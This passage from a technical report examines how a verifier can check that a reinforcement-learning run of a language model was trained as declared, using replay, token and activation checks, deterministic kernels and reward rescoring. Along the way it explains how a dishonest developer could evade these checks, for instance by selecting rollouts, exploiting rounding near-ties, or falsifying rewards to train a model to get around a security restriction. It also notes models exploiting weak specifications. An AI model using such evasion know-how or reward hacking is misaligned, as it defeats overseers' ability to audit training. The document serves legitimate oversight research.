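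Waiting for the longest rollouts is another source of inefficiency. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found that 17–57% of the generating engines' time was idle during the rollout phase. (An engine is one running copy of the model. They counted an engine as busy if it had even a single rollout in progress, so the figures leave out the inefficiency of running an almost empty batch.)

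The rollout phase can't finish faster than

max(*b*, *L*)

where *b* is the average busy time per engine and *L* is the time the longest rollout takes. In every workload that Gholipour and colleagues tested, *L* was the larger of the two. Even a scheduler that knew all the lengths in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary one. A verifier can read the lengths in the transcript, but by the same reasoning this won't let it finish sooner on the same number of engines.

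The replay can use fewer engines than the prover did, though. Suppose the prover ran four engines and they were idle 25% of the time, so *b* was 0.75*L*. Ideally, three engines could do the same work in the same time, using 25% fewer chip-hours. The real saving would be smaller, because fuller batches slow each rollout down. Gholipour and colleagues found that each rollout produced tokens half as fast when an engine had 256 rollouts in progress as when it had only one.

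So idle time raises the verifier's cost above the prover's only when the prover had other work to fill the gaps and the verifier doesn't. The *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) reports that overlapping generation and training roughly doubled overall training speed. A verifier that replayed one step in isolation, running generation and then the update on the same amount of hardware, would lose that gain, and *m* would be about 2. Better scheduling can have an effect of similar size. *Seer* (2025) reports up to 2.04 times the rollout throughput of earlier synchronous systems, partly from using the lengths of finished answers to predict those of other answers to the same prompt.

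A factor of 2 is probably too pessimistic for a competent verifier. Each sampled step starts from a recorded checkpoint, so the verifier can replay several at once and give idle chips work from another step. If the transcript contains the rollouts, the verifier can also start replaying the update right away, whereas the prover had to wait for the tokens to be generated. The prover also has some idle time even when it overlaps its phases. In one workload, Gholipour and colleagues found that the engines' idle share rose from 17% to 27% when they allowed the trainer to use data up to two steps old.

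Replaying a step requires loading a checkpoint, which the prover mostly avoids because its weights stay in memory between steps. The memory-chip maker Micron reports that IBM's entry in the MLCommons benchmark loaded the trillion-parameter checkpoint at over 600 GiB per second. At that speed, loading 14 TB takes about 22 seconds. If 1,024 chips sit idle during the load, they waste about 6 chip-hours, or 3% of a 218-chip-hour RL step. The same wait would nearly double the chip-hours needed to replay a single 6.7-chip-hour pretraining step, so pretraining gains more from replaying long segments.

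With slow storage, waiting for data could use more chip-hours than the replay. Transferring 14 TB over a link of 5 gigabits per second takes 6.2 hours, and 1,024 chips sitting idle for that long would waste about 6,400 chip-hours, 29 times what the step uses. A verifier can avoid this by copying the sampled checkpoints to fast local storage before it reserves the chips.

Replaying some steps requires more than one checkpoint. *Laminar* (2025) describes a system with overlapping phases, in which different groups of rollouts can use different versions of the weights at the same time. To regenerate every rollout in a step, the verifier would have to load each of those versions, but it would need the optimizer state only for the version the update starts from.

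### Storing the checkpoints

At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take 2 TB. The optimizer state commonly adds a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each, so the total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB. MLCommons uses a similar total for this model size, 15 TB, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state. Saving a checkpoint after each of the 1,000 steps therefore takes 2 PB (petabytes, or thousands of terabytes) for the weights alone and 14 PB with the optimizer state. For Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), the totals would be 5.6 PB and 39 PB.

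The rollouts are tiny by comparison. At 4 bytes per token, all 131 billion generated tokens fit in about 0.5 TB.

Developers save checkpoints anyway, to recover from hardware failures. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 chips should save one every 9.3 minutes. But the developer can delete these checkpoints once newer ones exist, and has to keep any that are part of a transcript until the verifier has chosen its sample.

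The prover can save storage by keeping checkpoints less often, but then each check takes more compute. If it keeps one every 10 steps, the verifier has to start at the last checkpoint before the sampled step and continue to the next one. Regenerating everything in between would multiply the compute by 10. The verifier can instead regenerate rollouts only for the sampled step and, for the other nine, replay the updates using their recorded rollouts. Each update takes 25% of the compute of a full step, so the total is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 steps. The table covers the case where each sampled step falls in a different interval.

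| Full checkpoint kept every | Storage for 1,000 steps | Replay per sampled step, regenerating everything | Replay per sampled step, regenerating only that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 14 PB | 1 step | 1 step |
| 5 steps | 2.8 PB | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| 10 steps | 1.4 PB | 10 steps | 3.25 steps |
| 50 steps | 0.28 PB | 50 steps | 13.25 steps |

Checking ten steps thus takes 1% of the run's compute with a checkpoint at every step and 3.25% with one every 10 steps. The extra compute also tests the updates of the other replayed steps. However, replay error accumulates over the longer interval, so the verifier has to accept larger differences. This is a particular problem if the verifier regenerates the sampled step's rollouts from weights it rebuilt itself, because small errors in those weights can change the tokens.

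Storing only the changes to the weights would largely solve that problem. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that a reinforcement-learning step leaves about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights unchanged. The optimizer changes nearly all of the more precise 32-bit copies, but the 16-bit format can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, and reinforcement learning's low learning rates keep most changes below that. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a file of the changed weights averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the whole set, and allowed exact reconstruction.

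At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 15 GB per step, or 15 TB for the run instead of 2 PB. Miahi and Belilovsky tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and one family of optimizers, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* supports the extrapolation, where the per-step differences for a trillion-parameter model compress to "a handful of gigabytes". These files leave out the 32-bit weights and the optimizer state, so they are enough to regenerate rollouts but not to replay an update. A prover could store the small files for every step and a full checkpoint every 10 steps, about 1.4 PB in total, so that the verifier has the exact policy for any sampled step.

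The same finding complicates the comparison at the end of a replay. If 99% of the 16-bit weights don't change during a step, they will match the verifier's whether or not the prover performed the declared update. The verifier has to compare the weights that did change, or the 32-bit copies.

### Pretraining safeguards that don't carry over

In pretraining, Choi and colleagues supplement replay with tests that need less compute, an estimated 1.3% of the amount used for the original training. Several of these tests require the data to exist before training starts.

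The main one fixes the order of the data. The prover hashes its dataset together with a random number, and the hash determines the training order. Changing a single bit of one document changes the whole order, so the prover has to choose its data before it knows the weights they will be used to update, and can't construct a batch whose gradient moves the weights wherever it likes.

In reinforcement learning the model generates the training data, so the prover always has the weights before the data exists. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning for this reason, and Baker and colleagues agree that a random data order isn't possible there. Suppose a prover generates 80,000 rollouts in a step and records only the 8,192 whose combined gradient best serves an undeclared goal. A verifier could regenerate the recorded rollouts from their seeds and replay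 the update, and both checks would pass, because every recorded rollout is a real output of the declared policy.

Choi and colleagues offer a variant for data that arrive in instalments, in which the prover computes a new random order for each one. Treating each step's rollouts as an instalment wouldn't help much. The prover would still choose the contents knowing the weights, and if the step makes a single update, the order of the rollouts hardly matters, because the gradient is an average over all of them.

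Committing to prompts and seeds in advance could prevent this if the prover had to derive each rollout's seed from a hash of the committed prompts and the rollout's position in the run. Each position would then have only one permitted rollout, so the prover couldn't choose among several. But the verifier would still have to run the model to confirm that the recorded text came from that seed. A safeguard that takes a few hashes in pretraining could therefore take as much compute in reinforcement learning as generation does, 70% of the step, unless there is a way to test the recorded tokens with less.

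Baker and colleagues suggest a timing constraint that might also help. During the run, the verifier could supply a random value that affects how the model samples its output, which would prove that the prover generated the rollouts after receiving the value. If the prover also had to commit to each batch soon afterwards, it would have little time to search for useful rollouts. This method requires contact with the verifier throughout training, whereas replay can wait until the run is over.

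It is less clear whether the memorisation test, which accounts for most of the 1.3%, carries over to reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues, who tested only pretraining, found that a model is temporarily better at predicting the data it has just trained on. A verifier can tell whether a checkpoint really followed training on a segment by measuring the loss on 1% of that segment's data. Reinforcement learning makes some rollouts more likely and others less likely, so a test would at least have to treat the two groups separately. The effect may also be weaker, because Choi and colleagues saw less memorisation near the end of pretraining, when the learning rate was low, and learning rates in reinforcement learning are low throughout.

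Losing the memorisation test would matter most for "gluing", in which a prover presents parts of two different runs as one. The join usually causes an abnormally large jump in the weights, which takes little compute to detect in either kind of training. But a prover can disguise the jump by inserting artificial checkpoints between the two runs. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, the memorisation test exposed these checkpoints because the model hadn't memorised the declared data. Without such a test, the verifier would have to catch the false steps by replaying them, and a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including any given step.

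## Checking recorded rollouts without generating them again

If the transcript contains the rollouts, the verifier can check them without generating them again, which is the slowest part of the step. It feeds each recorded rollout through the declared model in one parallel pass and checks whether the model would have generated those tokens. For the example run, this prefill check reduces the compute needed to check a step from 218 chip-hours to about 104. If the replayed update can supply the same information, the total falls to about 66 chip-hours.

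### One pass over a known text

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how well it would fit next. These scores depend only on the earlier tokens, which a recorded rollout already contains, so the verifier can compute the scores at all 16,000 positions together in one prefill pass. Tool output goes through the same pass, but the verifier ignores the scores at those positions.

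Checking recorded rollouts without generating them again saves chip time but not FLOP. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives prefill 3–5 times the throughput of decode, a figure cited from earlier work and not measured in the paper. Timings from reinforcement learning suggest a larger factor. In *MJ*, generation took 6.6 times as long as the pass that recomputes token probabilities, which is a prefill pass. In the example run, the update's utilisation is 8.4 times that of generation, so a forward pass as efficient as the update would take 8.3% of the step's time, compared with 70% for generation.

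Waiting time on the prover's side accounts for part of these larger ratios. None of them comes from a verifier checking long rollouts of a very large model. The estimates below use a factor of 4, which is in the middle of the range that Karvonen and colleagues cite but is probably too low for 16,000-token rollouts.

A prefill check is also less sensitive to rounding differences than regenerating the rollout. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-8B on different chips and software with the same seeds, the recorded token matched the verifier's choice about 99% of the time. At that rate, a 16,000-token rollout contains more than a hundred mismatches. A regenerated rollout would diverge from the record at the first mismatch. In a prefill check, the verifier always continues from the recorded tokens, so it can count the mismatches and measure their size.

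### Token-DiFR

Sampling software draws its random numbers from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can draw the same numbers. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses this to predict each token almost exactly. It works with a common sampling method called the Gumbel-Max trick.

1. At each position, the generator draws a noise value *g<sub>i</sub>* for every token *i* in the vocabulary. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which means that *g<sub>i</sub>* = −ln(−ln *u*) for a random number *u* between 0 and 1.
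2. The generator adds the noise to the logits, *z<sub>i</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *T g<sub>i</sub>*, and writes the token with the highest total. *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how varied the output is. Over many draws, each token wins as often as the model's probabilities say it should.
3. The verifier gets the logits from its prefill pass, draws the same noise from the recorded seed and finds the token that wins in its own calculation.
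4. The score of the recorded token is the verifier's highest total minus the recorded token's total. If the two tokens agree, the score is 0. A cap limits very large scores. It also applies to any recorded token that the sampling rules exclude, for instance because only the 50 tokens with the highest logits are eligible.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold that it set using honest runs.

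Suppose a rollout contains the three tokens "x = 5" and the temperature is 1. The table shows invented values for the recorded token and its closest alternative at each position.

| Position | Recorded token: logit + noise | Closest rival: logit + noise | Verifier's choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "x": 2.10 + 0.40 = 2.50 | "so": 1.60 − 0.30 = 1.30 | "x" | 0 |
| 2 | "=": 1.20 + 0.50 = 1.70 | "is": 0.80 + 0.92 = 1.72 | "is" | 0.02 |
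| 3 | "5": 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | "4": 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.10 | "4" | 2.40 |

The first token matches. At the second position the two totals are nearly tied, and a rounding difference of 0.02 in the prover's logits would explain why the prover wrote "=". At the third, rounding would have to explain a gap of 2.4. The "5" is suspicious because the noise at that position didn't favour it. Its low probability alone wouldn't make it suspicious, since an honest rollout contains some unlikely tokens.

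Even so, one such token proves little. In honest runs of Qwen3-8B, about one token in 10,000 had a gap of around 2 or more, not counting tokens that the sampling rules excluded, so a 16,000-token rollout would have one or two. The average gap is more informative. It was below 0.005 in the honest runs, about 0.05 when the prover had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, and 0.38 when it had used a different seed.

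The seed test is the most useful one for reinforcement learning because it makes seeds fixed in advance enforceable. Such seeds would stop a prover from generating extra rollouts and recording only the ones it prefers, as long as the verifier can tell when a rollout came from a different seed. A wrong seed still reproduces 76–85% of the tokens, since many positions have only one plausible continuation, but the mismatches in the rest reveal it within a few hundred tokens. The verifier can therefore enforce the seeds with a prefill pass, without regenerating the rollouts.

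The prover still has a little freedom to choose between nearly tied tokens. It could record either "is" or "=" at the second position above, let the model continue from whichever it preferred, and attribute any mismatch to rounding. Karvonen and colleagues find that there are usually only two or three candidate tokens where the verifier and the prover differ, but a long rollout has many such positions. To search through the alternatives, the prover would have to generate extra text. Recording too many second choices would also raise the mismatch rate, which the verifier can compare with the rate in honest runs.

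### How honest runs set the threshold

The threshold depends on how much variation between honest runs the verifier has to allow. Karvonen and colleagues generated roughly a million tokens with each set-up. The set-ups covered two kinds of GPU, two software packages, and the model running on one chip or split across four. A million tokens is under 1% of what the example run generates in one step, so calibration would take little compute even if the verifier had to repeat it as the policy changed.

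For two 8-billion-parameter models, pooling all the honest set-ups hardly weakened the test. The results were worse for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. With one software package, its honest scores averaged 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from compressing the weights to 4 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main results. When the verifier used the same type of GPU, the same split across chips and the same software as the prover, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation they tried.

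A verifier of a training run can ask for that information, so it should usually be able to match the prover's set-up. The example run's rollouts are long enough for the verifier to judge each one separately, since Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000–10,000 tokens. But they only tested outputs of up to 512 tokens and models of up to 30 billion parameters. They mostly tested misconfigurations, such as a wrong temperature, rather than a prover who designs its rollouts to pass.

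If the prover doesn't record its seeds, the verifier has to use a weaker test, which checks whether the recorded tokens are about as probable on average as they should be. This test needs 5–10 times as many tokens to detect some deviations, and a prover can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average matches the expected value.

Speculative decoding also needs more records. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Cheng and colleagues used it to speed up rollouts. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues consider, the transcript would have to label each token as an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token from the large model, and the verifier would run both models over the text. They outline this method but haven't tested it.

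### Activation fingerprints

Other methods compare the model's internal state. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Storing the final layer's activations for Llama 3.1 8B would take 8,192 bytes per token, so the prover stores a short fingerprint instead.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the fingerprint is the 128 largest activations in the final layer, recorded once every 32 tokens. Large values are easier to reproduce because rounding affects them less. The prover encodes the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. For the example run, the fingerprints take up about 1 TB, twice as much as the rollouts.

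The verifier runs the recorded text through the model and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. Each activation is stored as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs across different GPUs and software. Adding an undeclared instruction to the prompt changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no misses in these tests. Validation took 81 milliseconds with Llama-2-13B, the same as comparing the raw activations, so decoding the fingerprint adds very little time to the forward pass.

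Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both parties derive from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a handful, and the verifier measures the distance between its result and the prover's. With 32 tokens of text and the same type of GPU on both sides, Activation-DiFR needed about 0.3 bytes per token to detect a cache compressed to 8 bits, while TOPLOC needed about 0.6. When the prover generated text with the mixture-of-experts model on A100s and the verifier checked it on H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

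The next table compares the two DiFR methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with several honest set-ups pooled. It gives the smallest tested batch that separated honest from deviating text almost perfectly, at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

| Deviation | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 1,000 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Cache compressed to 8 bits | 10,000 tokens | 16 tokens |
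| Wrong seed | 300 tokens | Not detected |
| Temperature 1.1, declared as 1.0 | Not detected with 10,000 | Not detected |

Fingerprints need far fewer tokens because activations vary continuously. Two models that produce the same token usually have slightly different activations, but Token-DiFR can detect a difference between the models only when their tokens differ.

### A text can fit a model that didn't write it

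Activation-DiFR misses the wrong seed because activations depend only on the text and the weights, not on how the generator chose the tokens. If a prover wrote a rollout by hand or with another model, then ran it through the declared model and stored the resulting fingerprint, the fingerprint would match. Ong and colleagues note a related gap, in which a provider drafts text with a small model and uses the large one only to compute the fingerprints.

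This matters less for the customers these methods mainly serve. A company that sells access to a large model might secretly run a cheaper one, but it would have to run the large model anyway to compute valid fingerprints, which removes much of the saving. That doesn't deter a developer who wants to hide what it trained on, because it isn't trying to save computing. It might insert transcripts of autonomous tasks into a run declared as maths, or reward text that its policy would never have written. Fingerprints would confirm only that the declared model had processed that text.

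Token-DiFR is a stronger test of where the text came from than fingerprints are, because hand-written tokens would rarely have the highest score once the verifier adds the noise. The two methods work well together, since fingerprints can show from a few tokens that the declared weights processed the text at the declared precision.

The methods of Karvonen and colleagues and of Ong and colleagues may be unable to distinguish one policy version from the next. Ong and colleagues expect slight updates to a fine-tuned model to be much harder to detect than the changes they tested, and a reinforcement-learning step leaves about 99% of the 16-bit weights unchanged. But a prover probably gains little by misstating which of two almost identical policies generated a rollout. The differences would add up over dozens of steps and should become easier to detect, although neither group measured how quickly.

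### The example step with a prefill check

With a prefill check in place of regeneration, the cost of checking a step becomes

cost = *G*/*s* + *E* + *U*

where *G*, *E* and *U* are the shares of chip time for generation, for environments and rewards, and for the update, and *s* is the speed-up of prefill over generation. In the example run this is 0.70/4 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.475 of a full replay.

| How the verifier checks the rollouts | Share of a full replay | Chip-hours per step |
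|---|---|---|
| Regenerates them | 1.00 | 218 |
| Prefill, 3 times as fast | 0.53 | 117 |
| Prefill, 4 times as fast | 0.475 | 104 |
| Prefill, 5 times as fast | 0.44 | 96 |
| Prefill, as efficient as the update | 0.38 | 84 |
| One pass for the rollouts and the update | 0.30 | 66 |

Checking 1% of the steps would take 0.475% of the run's chip time. For each trained token, the verifier would use 1.9 times the chip time needed to replay a pretraining token, compared with 4 times for a full replay.

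The share of the step spent on generation matters more than the choice of *s*, because the update and the environments take 0.30 whatever *s* is. If generation takes 80% of the step and the update 15%, the result is 0.40. In Ma and colleagues' proof-writing run, where generation took about a third of the step, a fourfold speed-up would save only a quarter of the step.

### Sharing a pass with the update

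Replaying an update starts with a forward pass over the same rollouts, which computes a logit for every token at every position. If the update starts from the weights that generated the rollouts, these are the logits Token-DiFR needs. The verifier would only have to draw the noise and compare totals, which takes a tiny fraction of the 2*N* FLOP of each token's forward pass. The prefill check would then add almost no chip time, and the total for the step would fall to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, or 1.2 times the chip time of pretraining per trained token.

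This figure is derived from how the two checks work, not measured. It holds only if the step makes a single update with fresh rollouts, trains on everything it generated, and uses the same numerics for generation and training. Many real systems fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Trainers commonly make several updates per step. R1-Zero made 16, and after the first, the weights were no longer those that had generated the remaining rollouts, so the forward passes for the other 15 mini-batches would give the wrong logits. If the trainer recomputed the token probabilities before the first update, the verifier has to replay that pass anyway and can use it for the check. Other trainers take the probabilities straight from the generating software, which *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) calls bypass. The verifier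 would then have to add an extra forward pass, which brings the cost to about 0.38 if that pass is as efficient as the update.

Stale rollouts need the same extra pass, through the older policy that generated them. If a rollout spans two policy versions, the verifier may have to run its first part through both, because some systems recompute the context of an unfinished rollout after each weight update.

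Discarded rollouts never reach the update, but the verifier still needs to examine them, or the prover could use the discards to hide its selection. In the run where Chen and colleagues dropped 60% of their rollouts, the verifier would have to examine 1.5 discards for every rollout they trained on. If all the discards had run to full length, a forward pass over them would take half as much computing as the update. Many were unfinished, so it would take less.

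The last condition is the hardest to meet. Developers usually generate with one software package and train with another, and the two round differently. Even with identical weights, Qwen3-8B assigned slightly different probabilities to most tokens in the two packages. At one point in a maths answer, the training software gave a higher probability to ending the clause, where the generating software had continued it. In experiments with a smaller model, the average difference was small, but some tokens differed by about 1.0 in log-probability, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this mismatch separately from the change in probabilities that training causes. After the first mini-batch, a shared pass would mix the two, and the verifier couldn't tell how much of a gap came from rounding.

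The extra noise may be tolerable for dense models. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, changing the software package barely changed the scores of the 8-billion-parameter models. For the mixture-of-experts model, the same change produced honest scores as high as those from 4-bit weights, so a shared pass might not detect that the generator had used the wrong precision. The pass should still detect a wrong seed, which raised the average score to 0.27.

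*FP8-RL* (2026) describes two ways to narrow the gap. The generator can record which experts it used for each token so that the trainer uses the same ones, or both packages can use a more precise 16-bit number format. Recording the experts would also help a verifier, but it makes the transcript larger, and the verifier would need some assurance that the recorded choices were plausible.

### The price of exact reproducibility

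The verifier could avoid these tolerances if the prover's system always gave the same result for the same input, but ordinary systems don't. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. A major cause is that the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests the chip is processing together.

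A kernel is a program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Batch-invariant kernels do the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size, but they lack some of the optimisations that make large batches fast. *LLM-42* (2026) measured matrix multiplication at 194 trillion operations per second with such a kernel and 527 trillion with a standard one. When one request in a batch had to be reproducible, the whole batch's throughput fell by 56%. *BlockLock* (2026) found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used package for generating text, more than doubled response times.

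Batch-invariant kernels can still give different outputs when the number of chips sharing each layer changes. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, generated text for the same prompts with 12 combinations of batch size and chip count. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs with standard kernels and about 8 with batch-invariant ones. Their own kernels add numbers in the same tree pattern for any number of chips, which made all 12 outputs identical. The generating and training software also agreed to the last bit, which would make the shared pass an exact test. With both kinds of kernel, response times rose by 22–63%.

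Newer systems report smaller slowdowns. BlockLock leaves the standard kernels unchanged and keeps the batch shape fixed, so the software always picks the same order of operations. *CoRun* (2026) also fills batches to a constant size, because it found that most standard kernels give a token the same result at any position in a batch of that shape. *Detent* (2026) claims nearly the speed of unmodified software. The claim that matters most for frontier training is in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which reports that its kernels are batch-invariant and produce bitwise-identical results across pretraining, post-training and inference with "minimal performance overhead", but gives no figure.

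The prover has to accept the slowdown for the whole run, since it doesn't know which steps the verifier will choose. The last column below applies each reported slowdown to the 70% of the example run spent on generation, assuming chip time grows in proportion to response time.

| System | Increase in response time | Added chip time for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, in *BlockLock* | More than 100% | More than 70% |
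| Zhang, Ding and colleagues, both kinds of kernel | 22–63% | 15–44% |
| Same source, batch-invariant kernels only | 10–33% | 7–23% |
| *BlockLock*, fixed batch shape | 5.4–6.9% | 4–5% |

These measurements come from models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the BlockLock tests used batches of only four sequences, so the results may not carry over to a large run.

Statistical tolerance takes much less chip time than exact kernels because it doesn't slow the prover down. With a 1% sample, replacing a separate prefill check with an exact shared pass would save the verifier at most 0.175% of the run's chip time. For that saving to outweigh the slowdown, exact kernels would have to slow generation by less than 0.25%. With a 10% sample, the limit would be 2.5%, still below every measured slowdown in the table.

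A verifier who wants matching bits could instead generate the sampled rollouts again in their original batches, if the prover records which rollouts shared each batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that standard software gives identical results when the chip type, software versions, number format and split across chips are the same. Batch size still affected the results, although in prefill it stopped mattering above about 4,000 tokens. Generating the rollouts again would lose the compute saved by using prefill, so the check would take as much compute as a full replay. With a 1% sample, that is 1% of the run's compute, which is less than the lowest measured overhead of making the prover's system batch-invariant.

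Exact reproducibility would leave the prover no near-ties to exploit, which might justify the extra expense. Developers may also want it because it can make training more stable. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with ordinary generating software and once with software that matched the trainer exactly. The ordinary run's reward rose to 0.574 and then collapsed to 0.255, while the matched run kept improving and reached 0.753. In smaller-scale tests, correction methods, which limit the influence of tokens on which the generating and training software disagree, came close to the results of exact matching. A developer with a stability problem might therefore choose those methods instead, in which case the verifier would still have to allow for rounding.

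## Rerunning environments and rescoring rewards

A prefill check tests only the tokens that the model wrote, not the environment's responses or the rewards. The verifier can take both from the record, feeding the stored responses to the model and using the stored rewards in the update. Or it can rerun the environment with the recorded commands, compare the new responses with the stored ones, and run the grader on the outcome.

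Using the record takes almost no extra compute and works even if the original environment no longer exists. But it shows only that the model would have written those tokens given those responses. Suppose a developer declares that it rewarded the model for fixing software bugs, when it actually rewarded rollouts in which the model got around a security restriction. Every rollout is a real output of the declared policy, so the prefill check passes. The update also replays correctly, because the verifier uses the false rewards. Only running the declared tests would show that the rewards didn't come from them. A prover could also declare a harmless code repository when the responses came from a different system. Checking the model's tokens wouldn't expose this, but rerunning a few commands in the declared environment probably would.

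A verifier therefore has to rerun some environments to confirm that the declared task was used. It can do this without the model, because the commands are already in the transcript. If an environment's response differs from the record, the verifier can continue with the next recorded command and count the mismatches, much as it continues from recorded tokens in a prefill check. It has to ignore harmless differences, such as timestamps and process numbers. It should also use the recorded rewards in the update and compare the rescored ones separately. Otherwise one unreliable test would change the advantages of a whole group and make an honest update look wrong.

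The table lists the main sources of reward, roughly from the cheapest to replay to the hardest.

| Source of reward | What the transcript must hold | What the verifier reruns | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer checker | Reference answers, checker code | The checker, on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| Unit tests or proof checker | Submitted program, tests or specification, software versions, time and memory limits | The tests or checker, on ordinary processors | Yes, apart from timeouts and a few unreliable tests |
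| Sandboxed software task | Disk image, commands and responses, final changes, tests, network and resource settings | Commands and tests, on processors with several GB of memory per sandbox | Usually, with the same settings |
| Machine-learning engineering task | Data, held-out answers, submitted code, seeds | The submitted training program, on processors or AI chips | Roughly |
| Learned reward model | Its weights | One prefill pass, on AI chips | Up to rounding |
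| Model judge | Its weights, instructions, seeds and written verdicts | A prefill check of the verdicts, on AI chips | Up to rounding, if the verifier has the weights |
| Computer-use task | Snapshot of the starting machine, every action and screenshot | The actions, on virtual machines | Often not |
| Live website | Every request and response | Nothing reliable | No |
| Human rating | Ratings and the raters' instructions | Nothing | No |

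### Checkers and tests

*ProRL Agent* (2026) reports that a full software test suite can take several minutes to run. Checking a maths answer, however, is so quick that a verifier might as well rescore every exact answer in a sampled step.

Proof checkers are almost as convenient. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the feedback from three of them as binary, automatic and deterministic. Ma and colleagues found one exception, timeouts, in their proof-writing run. They allowed 30 seconds for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and 90 seconds for Nagini, a checker for Python. A Dafny proof that passed in 29 seconds on the prover's processor might take 31 on the verifier's and fail. If the transcript includes running times, the verifier can give such cases more time.

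The checker alone may not be enough to recompute the reward. Ma and colleagues gave partial credit for the share of a proof that was complete and subtracted points for changing the specification. When the model had to write both code and proof, a second, frozen model rewrote each proof, and the rollout received the higher of the two scores. Recomputing that reward requires the scoring code and possibly the second model's weights.

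The checker calls didn't limit the speed of the run. They overlapped with the generation of other rollouts, and lowering the timeout didn't shorten a step. Nagini has a long start-up time, so the system kept checker processes running between calls, which made each call roughly ten times faster. A verifier could run its checkers the same way while its AI chips replay the update.

Rescoring can confirm that a reward came from the declared grader, but not that the grader measures what the developer says it does. In Tan's first Dafny experiment, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from the model exploiting weak specifications. A verifier that reran the checker would have gotten the same rewards, and would have had to examine the specifications as well to detect the problem.

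In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a low-compute test of this kind for software tasks. Before training, their system at Amazon confirms that each task's reference solution passes the tests and that an empty solution fails. This exposed two tasks that a model could pass by doing nothing. The check took 0.06–0.14 sandbox-hours per task, so checking all 512 tasks in a step of the example run would take about 31–72 sandbox-hours.

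### Software sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the model can run commands and edit files. How much of a rollout the verifier has to rerun to rescore it depends on where the tests ran. In Yan and colleagues' system, the trainer extracts the model's changes as a patch, applies the patch in a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there, so the verifier can rescore the patch without repeating any earlier command. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a system that runs the tests in the rollout's own sandbox and then destroys it, so the verifier would have to repeat all the commands to rebuild the final state before running the tests.

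Unfinished rollouts complicate this further. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the system paused slow rollouts and resumed them in a later batch, in a sandbox that still contained half-finished edits. The verifier would need the commands from both periods. If the sandbox failed during the pause, the system marked the rollout as failed. The verifier can't reproduce such a crash, and a dishonest prover could invent crashes to discard unwanted rollouts. One defence would be to rescore discarded rollouts that had reached a final answer. If the crashes were real, these should succeed about as often as similar rollouts the prover kept.

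A test's verdict can change with the settings it runs under. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 500 real software issues while varying eight settings, including processor limits, memory, network access and the time zone. The verdict depended on the settings in 15 cases, 11 of them because of network access, and two other tasks were unreliable. In a larger collection of 2,401 tasks, 115 (4.8%) depended on the settings. They also found 22 tasks that ran out of memory with 8 GiB but passed with 16 GiB.

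With the settings fixed, the results were much more stable. Yan and colleagues graded 2,103 submissions twice in fresh sandboxes, and the two verdicts always agreed. The true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.14% (at 95% confidence), or about 12 rollouts in a step of 8,192. A verifier should expect a few honest mismatches on tasks like these. Hundreds of them, or a pattern that consistently favours one kind of behaviour, would be cause for concern.

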